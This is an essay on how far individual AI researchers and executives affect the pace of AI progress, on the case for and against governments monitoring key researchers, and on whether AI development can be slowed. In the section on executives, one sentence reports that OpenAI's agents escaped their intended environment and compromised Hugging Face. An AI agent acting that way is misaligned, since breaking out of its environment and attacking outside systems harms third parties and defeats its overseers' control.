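The shortage of chips is one reason to think individuals matter. A laboratory that can run only a few large experiments at a time needs people who know which ones are worth running. If a team has ten ideas for improving a training method, the careful approach is to test each one separately. Somebody with very good intuition might combine all ten in a single large run, which researchers call a "yolo run", and get it to work. Ten people with ordinary intuition can't do this by pooling their efforts.

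Top researchers also know things their companies have never published, including which expensive experiments failed. If nine out of ten approaches to a problem don't work, a researcher who remembers which nine can save a new employer nine experiments. Outsiders seem to find this knowledge hard to get. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can study what richer rivals release.

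Companies also pay as if individual researchers mattered a great deal. A few researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at the leading labs. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* (2025) mentions a rumored offer of more than $200 million to the head of Apple's AI models.

There is much less direct evidence of how much researchers differ in judgment. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed about which of two was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed their ratings in pairs and felt strongly confident in them. Low agreement could mean that nobody is very good at spotting promising research in advance, or that only a few people are. The study can't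 distinguish between these possibilities because it measured agreement, not whether the proposals would have worked. The proposals also all came from one AI model, so they may have been more alike than the ideas in a real laboratory.

### Large pay gaps from small differences in ability

In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho argues that we should expect huge pay differences even if the best researchers are only slightly better than the rest. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the "superstar effect". It requires that a person's work reach a very large market and that hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, but most people don't know who came second, and no team of slower runners could have replaced him.

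Ho's main example is a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two insights. Suppose each insight is worth $30 million, because the company can build it into models with hundreds of millions of users. The company should then be willing to pay up to $30 million extra for the superstar, who is only 50% better than the others.

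So pay is a poor measure of the gap in ability. Still, if the superstar leaves, the laboratory gets two insights instead of three, and ordinary hiring won't bring back the third. Losing a third of its insights is serious, but the loss is far smaller than one would guess from a salary thirty times higher. The laboratory may lose nothing if it employs a second superstar who would find the same three insights.

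Some of the pay is for managing teams, which many top researchers do, and for what a recruit may know about a competitor's experiments. That knowledge helps the new employer catch up but adds nothing to the field's overall knowledge. Laboratories also believe they are racing for an enormous prize, so even a small improvement in their chances may seem worth a lot of money. Ho compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

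Salary records support the view that pay depends heavily on the size of the market. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment data. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings at the 99th percentile, adjusted for inflation, rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Pay began to climb steeply around the time of the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Industry pay probably rose because companies found much more valuable uses for the best researchers' skills, not because those researchers became more than three times as able in 20 years.

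These figures end before the recent competition for talent. They also leave out unexercised stock options and anyone who never published a paper, so they understate the highest earnings.

Akcigit and his colleagues also found signs that private knowledge is growing. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Those who left universities for companies then published 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities, and they obtained far more patents. A patent makes an invention public, but companies have no reason to patent a failed experiment. Outsiders would therefore find it harder to replace such a researcher now than when most of the field worked in universities, though the researcher's colleagues might still know much of the same information.

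### When a leading scientist dies

Nobody can test what would happen if leading AI researchers disappeared, but economists have studied the sudden deaths of eminent life scientists. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the coauthors of 112 who died while still active, and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had survived. After a death, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. The lower figure counts only papers that the dead scientist had no part in, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole decline.

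Coauthors who had worked on the most similar topics had a larger drop, about 12%. Neither working in the same place nor the dead scientist's connections to government funding made a clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5–8% loss adds up to the work of two to four typical coauthors, on top of the loss of the star's own research.

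But the death of an eminent scientist doesn't seem to shrink the field for long. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at the subfields in which 452 eminent scientists worked before they died. After the deaths, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those subfields, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Five years after a death, the additional papers fully made up for the missing ones.

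Newcomers to the subfield wrote many of the additional papers and brought in different and more recent ideas. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep these people out. Newcomers seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who was still working. A leading researcher can therefore limit a field to one approach as well as advance it.

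Applying these results to AI is risky. Azoulay and his colleagues warn against extending them to fields that depend on very expensive shared equipment, such as particle physics, and the leading AI laboratories fit that description much better than a typical medical laboratory. A newcomer with a good idea for training large models also needs chips. Five years is longer than the entire takeoff in many forecasts. The temporary loss could therefore matter more in AI than the eventual recovery, unless AI researchers fill gaps much faster than biologists do.

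### When stars change jobs

AI researchers who leave a lab usually join another one. The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic in a single month, and that four co-founders of the startup Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. Such moves can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. Their effect on the whole field is less clear, because the new employer gains at least part of what the old one loses.

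The best-known evidence on such moves comes from stock analysts. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance and the functioning of the group the star joined both fell sharply. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that the decline in stars' performance lasted at least five years and was worst for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm. For those who moved between firms of similar quality, it lasted two years. Stars who brought teammates or joined a stronger firm had no significant decline.

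Some of what looks like individual talent therefore depends on colleagues and the company. The Economist describes a similar pattern in American football. Wide receivers, who have to carry out complicated plans with teammates, did worse after changing teams, but punters, who mostly have to kick the ball well, did not. Most work on large AI models is closer to the receiver's job, since it involves shared code, huge clusters of chips and many other people.

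The Economist thinks hiring stars may make more sense in AI, where new knowledge is so valuable and a few people can have a large effect. This is compatible with the evidence on analysts, because a recruit could save a laboratory months by describing experiments another company has already run, yet do less impressive research there than before.

### How many departures would halve the pace

Coelho, a commenter on a discussion forum, asked how many AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over a year, if someone who knew exactly who was best chose them. Coelho suggested assuming about 10,000 such researchers whose contributions follow an 80/20 power law, where the most productive 20% do 80% of the work and the same rule applies again within the top group. So the top 4% do 64% of the work, and the top 0.8%, or 80 people, do 51%.

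The top fraction p of researchers does a share p^0.139 of the work. The number who would have to leave to halve the pace also depends on the parallel-effort exponent, λ. If λ is 1, the pace is proportional to the total work, so the people who leave must account for half of it, which takes about 70 people. If λ is 0.5, the pace is proportional to the square root of the work, so they must account for three-quarters of it, which takes about 1,250 people. The first row of the table gives these results, and the other rows assume less unequal contributions.

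| Share of all work done by the top 1% | Departures needed if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (80/20 power law) | 70 | 260 | 1,250 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 3,600 | 5,600 |

One forum commenter estimated the number at between 25 and 1,000, most likely below 250. This seems to match the first row well, but it isn't independent evidence, because the commenter admitted to having no relevant knowledge and had also started by guessing that a small share of employees contributes far more than the rest.

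We have good reason to doubt the first row, because an 80/20 power law implies that the best researcher out of 10,000 does 28% of all the work. The field would then slow noticeably whenever that person were away for long. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* cites research from the 1990s in which the top 1% of inventors were five to ten times as productive as the average inventor. That top 1% would produce only 5–10% of the total, which puts inventors in or slightly below the last row. But counts of inventions can hide large differences in value, so AI research could easily be more unequal. Nobody has measured how unequal AI researchers' contributions are well enough to choose a row with confidence.

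The calculation also assumes that contributions simply add up. The studies of sudden deaths suggest that the remaining researchers would become less productive, so fewer departures would be needed. But if each became 5–8% less productive, the correction would be small compared with the differences between the rows.

### Replacement and shared knowledge

Replacement makes a much bigger difference. The table assumes that nobody makes up for any of the missing work. In the most extreme case, the 80/20 power law with a λ of 1, halving the pace would require about 340 departures instead of 70 if others supplied 20% of the missing work, almost 900 if they supplied 30%, and about 2,700 if they supplied 40%. If they could always supply half, everyone would have to leave for the pace to halve.

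The effect of losing a group of researchers also depends on how long the field takes to recover. Suppose the pace halves on the day they leave, then recovers steadily over a year. The field would average 75% of its normal pace that year and end up three months behind. That delay could matter near the end of a short takeoff, but the pace itself would be back to normal.

When researchers leave, the laboratory keeps its chips, which is one reason to expect others to make up for much of the lost work. If the laboratory has more ideas than computing power, it can start running someone else's experiments the next day. Those experiments will probably be worse on average, as in Ho's example, but they will still have some value.

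Another reason is that researchers of similar ability tend to find the same things. Ho cites Cunningham and Shetty (2026). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* assumes that each researcher looks for ideas independently, and that ideas get harder to find as fewer remain. If each researcher finds a tenth of the ideas that the others have missed, ten researchers find 65% of all the ideas and nine find 61%, so losing one reduces output by about 6%. In a group of fifty, losing one reduces it by less than 0.1%. Real researchers divide up the work and think differently, so the true loss would be larger. But the model shows why a person can be extremely productive and still be easy to replace, if there are enough others of the same quality.

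Knowledge also spreads between laboratories. Researchers talk to each other, change jobs, and can learn a lot from what rivals release. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough may have a "four-minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories put much more effort into a problem once they know somebody has solved it.

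The inventor of an existing method matters much less to the field once others can carry on the work. An insight that nobody has had yet may depend more on one person. If only one researcher would have thought of it in the next five years, losing that researcher could delay it by years, and nobody would know what they were missing. Some ideas do occur to several people at once, as when two teams published the variational autoencoder a month apart. Such examples may make researchers look more replaceable than they are, because we don't hear about ideas that were lost with the only person who would have had them.

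### Researchers and executives

Executives can have a large effect on the pace without any special insight, because they decide what thousands of people work on and how a great many chips are used. They can order a pause in development, which a researcher can only argue for. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

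Under Tadepalli's formula for labor and compute, an executive who moved half of a company's research staff and half of its research chips to other work would halve its progress. If the chips stayed in research, the company would have to lose 72% of its research labor for progress to slow as much.

Executives also decide how much their companies share. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI "the path forward", but the company has since moved toward keeping its best models closed. In China, Baidu moved toward opening its models after DeepSeek released R1. Decisions like these can affect the pace at other companies, because those that can't download a strong model may have to build their own.

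But an executive's power is greatest inside the company. If one of four equally advanced laboratories stopped, the other three would carry on, and the frontier would move almost as fast as before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but also that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A board or investors who want faster progress can also look for another executive to deliver it, so an executive who wants to slow down may have less freedom than one who wants to speed up.

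Researchers can have similar power if enough of them act together, which is the idea behind petitions and proposals such as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. Their power depends on a company being unable to replace all of them at once, even if it could replace any one of them.

### When AI does more of the research

If AI could do everything the best researchers do, a company could run thousands of copies of it, and one person's resignation would hardly matter. Axios reports that some researchers see a narrowing window in which their expertise earns a premium, because AI may eventually automate much of their work.

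On the way there, however, the best researchers could become more important. Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest for people. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about their model, estimates that by March 2026 agents could advance an optimization problem about as far as a month of professional work would, before getting stuck until they had a stronger model or better tools. Adding more agents didn't help much, because even when one agent was as good as one person, two agents were not as good as two people. Once agents have made the easy improvements, the company has to pay people again for the hard ones. Researchers who mostly made easy improvements would lose their importance first.

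Judgment may be among the last things AI takes over. Baig and colleagues estimated in *TASTE* that human researchers agreed with the preferred answers 77% of the time on the final set of 92 pairs of research proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, give or take about ten percentage points, and 69% of the time when the two proposals addressed different questions. Almost all the models scored close to chance. The gap could close quickly, and the test covers only safety research. For now, though, a laboratory with millions of AI workers would have reason to want people who can tell them what to work on.

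Ho expects pay at the top to rise further as researchers spend more of their time "managing an army of Claudes". The same skill at directing research is far more valuable to a company when it is applied to more agents. If one person is 20% better at directing research than the next-best candidate, that advantage is worth two more assistants when the person directs ten, and 2,000 more AI agents when the person directs 10,000.

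That doesn't necessarily make the person important to the pace of progress. If somebody else takes over the researcher's agents, the company loses only about 2% of its research output if the researcher directed a tenth of its agents, and 17% if the researcher directed all of them. The effect on the pace therefore depends less on the number of agents than on how many people share in directing them.

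Good judgment is also easier to copy once AI has it. If the best human researchers were a hundred times better than average, an AI that matched them would speed up research far more than one that matched an average researcher. If the superstar effect explains most of the difference in pay, the gain would be smaller. In either case, laboratories could give every agent the same judgment, so no single person would have to supply it.

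If AI does nearly all of the research, executives could become more powerful, because they would still control the chips and would need fewer people's cooperation. A company that depends on thousands of human researchers has to worry about whether they will agree to do the work, but that constraint would mostly disappear.

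## Whether monitoring key researchers is justified

A government might want to track leading AI researchers to find a secret project, stop valuable knowledge from leaking, protect the researchers from attack, or restrain their research. Each aim calls for different measures. Finding a secret project means looking at people nobody suspects yet, whereas a laboratory already knows most of the people who could leak its secrets. Researchers may welcome protection, so a government can offer it rather than impose it. Most researchers don't want their work restrained, and restraining them achieves little if others can do the same work.

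Measures adopted for one aim can easily serve another. A list of experts who might need bodyguards would also help an official decide whom to stop at the airport.

### The case for watching people

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether governments would see an intelligence explosion coming. He saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for one. He expected the agencies to start monitoring "groups and individuals" when prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close. He thought governments might then nationalize any project that was making enough progress.

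How hard monitoring would be depends on the goal. An agency that only wants to follow the leading project can concentrate on the few best-funded projects. Preventing all unauthorized work would be much harder if, as Bostrom thought, AI research requires only a personal computer and people can do some of the theory with pen and paper. But he also thought it would be fairly easy to identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in general AI, since they usually have public careers. This is the best argument for watching people, because a small project might not need an unusual building or a large order of chips, but it would need somebody able to do the work.

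In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded from public journals alone that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. A similar silence would be much weaker evidence in AI, because companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

Bostrom was less confident that an agency could tell what the people it had identified were doing. An ordinary software business could hide a secret project, and only experts who read the code would discover what it was for. There are few such experts, so an agency could check only a few suspects this carefully. Some breakthroughs might also come with no earlier signs, and political leaders might ignore a correct warning.

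In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) called this discussion politically naive, particularly for assuming that technology companies weren't already part of the national security system. If Carrigan is right, officials can simply ask the largest projects what they are doing, and monitoring individuals would matter mainly for projects without those ties to government.

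Bostrom's premise that AI research may need only a personal computer now looks like the weakest part of the argument. Frontier research uses enormous numbers of chips, so a secret project would probably have to acquire many of them, hide inside a company that already has them, or find a method that needs far fewer. Monitoring researchers has the clearest advantage over tracking chips in the last case.

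*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys earlier proposals for controlling dangerous AI research. Most would regulate projects rather than individuals. Universities could set up review boards like those for medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival. Another proposal was a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend a line of research once a body of experts agreed there was a "reasonable level of concern" about it.

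The most far-reaching proposals involved international mass surveillance. Carl Shulman noted that AI could help analyze the information, and that AI inspectors could enforce treaties without exposing state secrets if they could report only violations. This would address a reasonable objection to inspections, but each country would still have to trust whoever built the inspector.

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but considered large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and politically unlikely. They thought the need for it depended on how easily somebody could build general AI in secret, and expected cutting-edge research to require investments that less elaborate monitoring could detect. They also discussed how hard it is to define dangerous research when there is no clear line between narrow and general AI. This has become harder because thousands of people now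 work on general-purpose models, so an interest in general AI no longer sets a few researchers apart.

### China's travel controls

China already restricts foreign travel by leading AI researchers. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official permission to travel abroad. China had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, sometimes including their families, but had not previously extended them to private technology companies.

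On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the controls now also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) explains that this isn't a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of all the restricted staff. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who said Beijing planned to add more people over time. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent when Meta bought the Chinese company Manus for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

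New exit rules also took effect on September 15. They let officials stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving, if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The approval requirement goes further because it applies to people based on their jobs, whether or not they have broken any rule. The State Council's stated purpose for the exit rules is also very broad: protecting sovereignty, security and development interests (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*).

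There is no public evidence of how well the controls work. They can make it harder for a restricted researcher to take a job abroad. They are probably less effective against leaks, since people don't have to travel to share what they know. They also give ambitious researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict, and Bloomberg expects some to face that choice early in their careers. So even if the controls keep more of China's current experts in the country, they could lead more future experts to leave.

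The family rules are the hardest part to defend. A researcher's children probably know no technical secrets, but keeping them in China makes the researcher more likely to come back. 吳 reports speculation that officials will justify the rules as a way to keep families safe, when the real purpose is to prevent whole families from fleeing. Whether or not this is true, it shows how officials could use protection as an excuse to restrict people.

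### Atomic spies and a Soviet geneticist

The American atomic bomb project had very strict security but still missed important spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist at the same laboratory, independently passed on similar information. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The stolen designs probably saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

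Some of the reasons for this failure also apply to AI. The project urgently needed rare skills, so it couldn't be very selective in hiring. Several agencies shared the job of catching spies. Most of the spies acted out of political conviction, so higher pay wouldn't have stopped them.

Security officials spent years investigating J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance in 1954, ending his government career, although nobody had shown that he passed on any secrets. In 2022 the US Secretary of Energy voided the decision because the process had been flawed. Meanwhile, the same security system missed real spies. We don't know how many other leaks it prevented, so we can't conclude that it was useless. But watching prominent people closely was a poor way to find the spies, who were far less prominent.

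Monitoring is more dangerous when nothing limits what the state can do with the results. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist who traveled the world to study agriculture. By 1929 the Soviet government had started a record of his activities because it feared he was conspiring with its political opponents. Officials seized him during a research trip in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. His rival Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, dominated Soviet biology into the 1960s. The state had correctly identified Vavilov as one of its most valuable scientists, but its persecution of him badly harmed Soviet agriculture.

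When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that weapons scientists who had lost their pay would sell their skills to other states. They tried a gentler approach, paying the scientists to do civilian research. Much of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, but those with Western grants were less willing to. Survey answers may not match what people would do, but this is at least some evidence that a good alternative can reduce the risk without restricting anyone.

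Money alone would have less effect on AI researchers who already earn millions of dollars a year. A government could instead offer something scarce even for them, such as large amounts of computing power for safety research. That might attract researchers who want to leave a risky project, but it wouldn't influence those who believe in it.

### Attacks on scientists and offers of protection

Protecting researchers is a serious concern. Frazier cites the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who found that attackers had captured, threatened, injured or killed more than 100 nuclear scientists since 1944. Frazier argues that such attacks can set a country back if few people could replace the victims.

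Two well-known nuclear programs continued after their scientists were killed, however. In 1980 unknown killers beat Yahya El-Meshad, the leader of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in Paris. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor the next year, and Iraq responded with a larger secret program that lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. In Iran, assassins killed four nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, but the country's stock of enriched uranium kept growing until a negotiated agreement limited it. Sanctions and sabotage affected Iran during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the killings delayed the program. It is even harder to tell for June 2025, when Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists while also bombing nuclear facilities. This history is a reason to protect AI researchers, and it does not support the idea that violence against them would stop AI.

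Frazier points out that the United States already protects most of what goes into AI. Export controls cover chips, companies guard their data and algorithms, and the government defends the energy supply. The country has no comparable plan to protect the people who work on AI. Some famous executives have bodyguards, but less well-known researchers and staff at poorer startups may have no protection.

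Frazier's proposals include a voluntary program modeled on witness protection. Few researchers would agree to a new name, but some might move to a city with more police if they faced a serious threat. The government could also subsidize security at AI companies, or set up a channel for researchers to report threats to agencies such as the FBI. Witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year. At that rate, covering 500 researchers would cost about $40 million a year, not much more than the annual pay of one of the best-paid AI researchers. The real cost would be higher, because people who keep their names and public careers are harder to protect.

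Since people could refuse this protection, it is much easier to justify than secret monitoring. Those who accept it must still tell the government about their plans and movements, and Frazier acknowledges that the program would depend on whether they trusted officials not to misuse the information. Frazier wants clear accountability and advice from a civil liberties board. A law that barred agencies from using protection records in investigations or travel decisions would also help. Without such a law, the researchers with the most reason to distrust the government would probably refuse protection, even if they were in danger.

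### Five hundred false alarms

Searching for a secret project among researchers is statistically difficult because very few of them are likely to be in one. Suppose that 10 of the world's 10,000 frontier AI researchers belong to a secret project, and that a government has a screen that flags 95% of the people in the project and clears 95% of everybody else. Nobody has shown that such an accurate screen is possible.

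The screen will flag nine or ten of the project's members and about 500 of the other 9,990 researchers (5%). Only about one in 54 of the people it flags will belong to the project. If there were no secret project, the screen would still flag about 500 people, so the number flagged would be almost useless for telling whether a project existed.

The table compares this with two ways of reducing false alarms.

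| Screen | Project members flagged | Other researchers flagged | Chance that a flagged person is in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 95% accurate screen | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| A second, independent 95% screen of those flagged | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| One strict screen that flags 30% of members and 0.1% of others | 3 | 10 | 23% |

A second screen helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but often they would be related. For example, a researcher who has gone quiet because of an illness or a confidential new job could look suspicious on both screens.

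A government looking for a secret project only has to find one of its members. The strict screen misses most of them, but if each of ten members has an independent 30% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one is 97%. This is the best statistical argument for monitoring people, but the 97% is optimistic because members of the same project would take the same precautions, and precautions that worked for one would probably work for all ten.

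False alarms would harm people even if nobody went to prison. If checking each one took an expert a month, 500 would take more than 40 years of expert work, and as Bostrom noted, such experts are scarce. Some of the researchers might lose access to their work during the checks. Officials would also be tempted to use shortcuts such as nationality or political opinions, which would concentrate the mistakes on innocent people in particular groups.

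When the researchers being monitored are in another country, a false alarm could cause an international crisis. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses a proposal for countries to deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They would need to observe each other's progress, and the proposal includes scientists' professional activities among the things to observe. A country that misread those activities might attack a harmless project and provoke retaliation. The spying could also add to the danger, because a spy who can see how far a rival has got may be able to steal its methods too.

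### Watching chips and companies instead

Monitoring people isn't necessary if something less intrusive would work as well. The obvious alternative is to track chips and data centers. Suppose there are 100 data centers large enough for frontier research and one contains a secret project. A screen with the same 95% accuracy would produce about five false alarms, so a flagged site would have about a one in six chance of containing the project. Inspecting a building also does much less harm than investigating a person.

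AI Frontiers warns that chips can be a misleading sign of a country's AI progress. A country that stockpiles them might only be preparing a national cloud-computing service. Another might make rapid progress through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did with R1, which surprised many American officials in January 2025. A government that had followed DeepSeek's researchers might have had more warning, but it could also have read the technical report DeepSeek had published weeks earlier on V3, the model R1 was built from. Tracking chips is therefore most likely to miss a secret new method that needs little hardware. It could also miss a hidden project that runs on chips with a legitimate use.

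Auditors inside companies could find a project of the second kind. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent experts to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors permanently inside certain companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor could ask what a large block of chips is being used for without learning about the user's private life. But auditors would miss projects outside the companies they cover, including any started by researchers who had recently left. Monitoring those researchers might reveal their projects.

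Companies could also report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their models are improving. Chan and colleagues point out that existing rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. They think stronger rules make most sense for companies at the frontier. Regular reports would give warning of an acceleration even if every employee behaved normally. But they would miss an unknown startup that wasn't required to report, and a dishonest company could submit false figures. Someone watching the researchers involved might notice either case sooner.

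Employees may know when a company's figures are false, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowing works better on larger projects. If each member has an independent 10% chance of reporting the project, the chance that somebody does is 65% for a team of ten and more than 99.9% for a team of a hundred. A small group of friends who all believe in what they are doing might never produce a whistleblower, but monitoring individuals might catch such a group.

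Monitoring could also discourage whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks officials are monitoring AI researchers may be less willing to contact a journalist or a regulator, especially if the government is one of the company's customers. The government could then lose a source with inside knowledge, while the screening it gained would produce hundreds of false alarms.

All of these alternatives could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow down every company except its favorite. Rules for companies are easier to challenge, though, because the companies know about them and can afford lawyers, while a researcher might never learn why a visa was denied or a job offer withdrawn.

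These comparisons support starting with chips and companies, and investigating a person only when there is specific evidence about them, such as a missing shipment of chips or a whistleblower's report. A court should have to approve the investigation and set an end date, as it would for other serious suspicions. Requiring specific evidence also makes the base rate much higher. If half the people the evidence points to are involved, a 95% accurate check will be correct for 19 of every 20 people it flags.

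Leaks are easier still to deal with, because a laboratory can limit how many people have access to its most valuable secrets and vet those who do. They would know about the checks when they took the job. These measures wouldn't have stopped Fuchs, whom British officials had cleared for secret work, but they would leave fewer people able to do what he did.

### Restraining individual researchers

The weakest reason to monitor researchers is to restrain them. Frazier gives an example of how this might work, without endorsing it. About a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's models had spent time at American institutions, so the United States might have delayed the company by monitoring those 50 or so people and making it hard for them to return to China.

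This is only easy to say in hindsight. When those researchers were in the United States, nobody knew that DeepSeek would succeed or that they would work there. To stop those 50, officials would have had to restrict many more Chinese students and academics, many of whom might have stayed and contributed to American research. DeepSeek could also have hired other people. Halving the pace of the whole field could take anywhere from dozens to thousands of departures.

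The United States tried something similar with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of communist ties, then kept him from leaving the country for about five years. In 1955 they let him go to China, where he led its missile development. He might have gone back anyway, but he had spent 15 years in the United States and had applied for citizenship shortly before he lost his clearance.

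A rule about dangerous research doesn't require anyone to guess which researchers matter most. If a government limits a certain kind of training run, the limit applies to whoever runs it, including a new replacement. Enforcing the limit between countries raises separate verification problems.

The most difficult case would be a method so efficient that somebody could build dangerous AI with a few chips. Tracking chips would then fail, and governments would feel much more pressure to watch people. But AI agents would probably be doing most of the research by then, so somebody could use the method without a distinguished career and might not be on a government's list of leading researchers.

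## How tractable it is to slow AI development

Whether people can slow AI down is a separate question from whether they should. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilization would probably delay superintelligence by several years. He is less sure about the slowdowns that real governments could organize, which might not work or might concentrate power too much.

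Slowing AI can include measures short of stopping all of it. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists reducing funding for the whole field, moving people and money from risky systems to safer ones, and halting particular kinds of work until there is strong evidence that they are safe.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that concern about safety or ethics has often delayed valuable technologies, sometimes for decades. This argument contradicts the common assumption that somebody will always build such a technology as soon as it becomes possible.

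One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. After some vaccinated children in a small 1960s trial developed rheumatic fever, American regulators blocked human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Another is genetic engineering. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments because engineered bacteria might spread disease. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar Conference the next year.

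Editing the genes of human embryos might make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, and countries didn't need a treaty to reach that position. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

These cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite economic pressure, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The biologists' pause lasted less than a year and affected a small field with little money at stake. A country that edited embryos would wait decades for any benefit, while a company with a better AI model can start selling it within weeks. Nuclear weapons are probably a closer match, and restraint there was partial. Only nine countries have them, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands.

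### Whether rivals have to race

Grace uses simple games to question whether AI development is an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. In another version, building also has a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. The table shows a player's average result.

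| Your choice | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build, no risk of destruction | −1 | +9 |
| Hold back, no risk of destruction | −10 | 0 |
| Build, 50% risk of destruction | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back, 50% risk of destruction | −10 | 0 |

If building AI carried no risk, you would do better by building it no matter what your rival did. With the risk, you do better by building it only if your rival builds it too. Carlsmith compares this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters do best by cooperating, but only if they expect the others to cooperate. A race can therefore start because each side expects the other to race.

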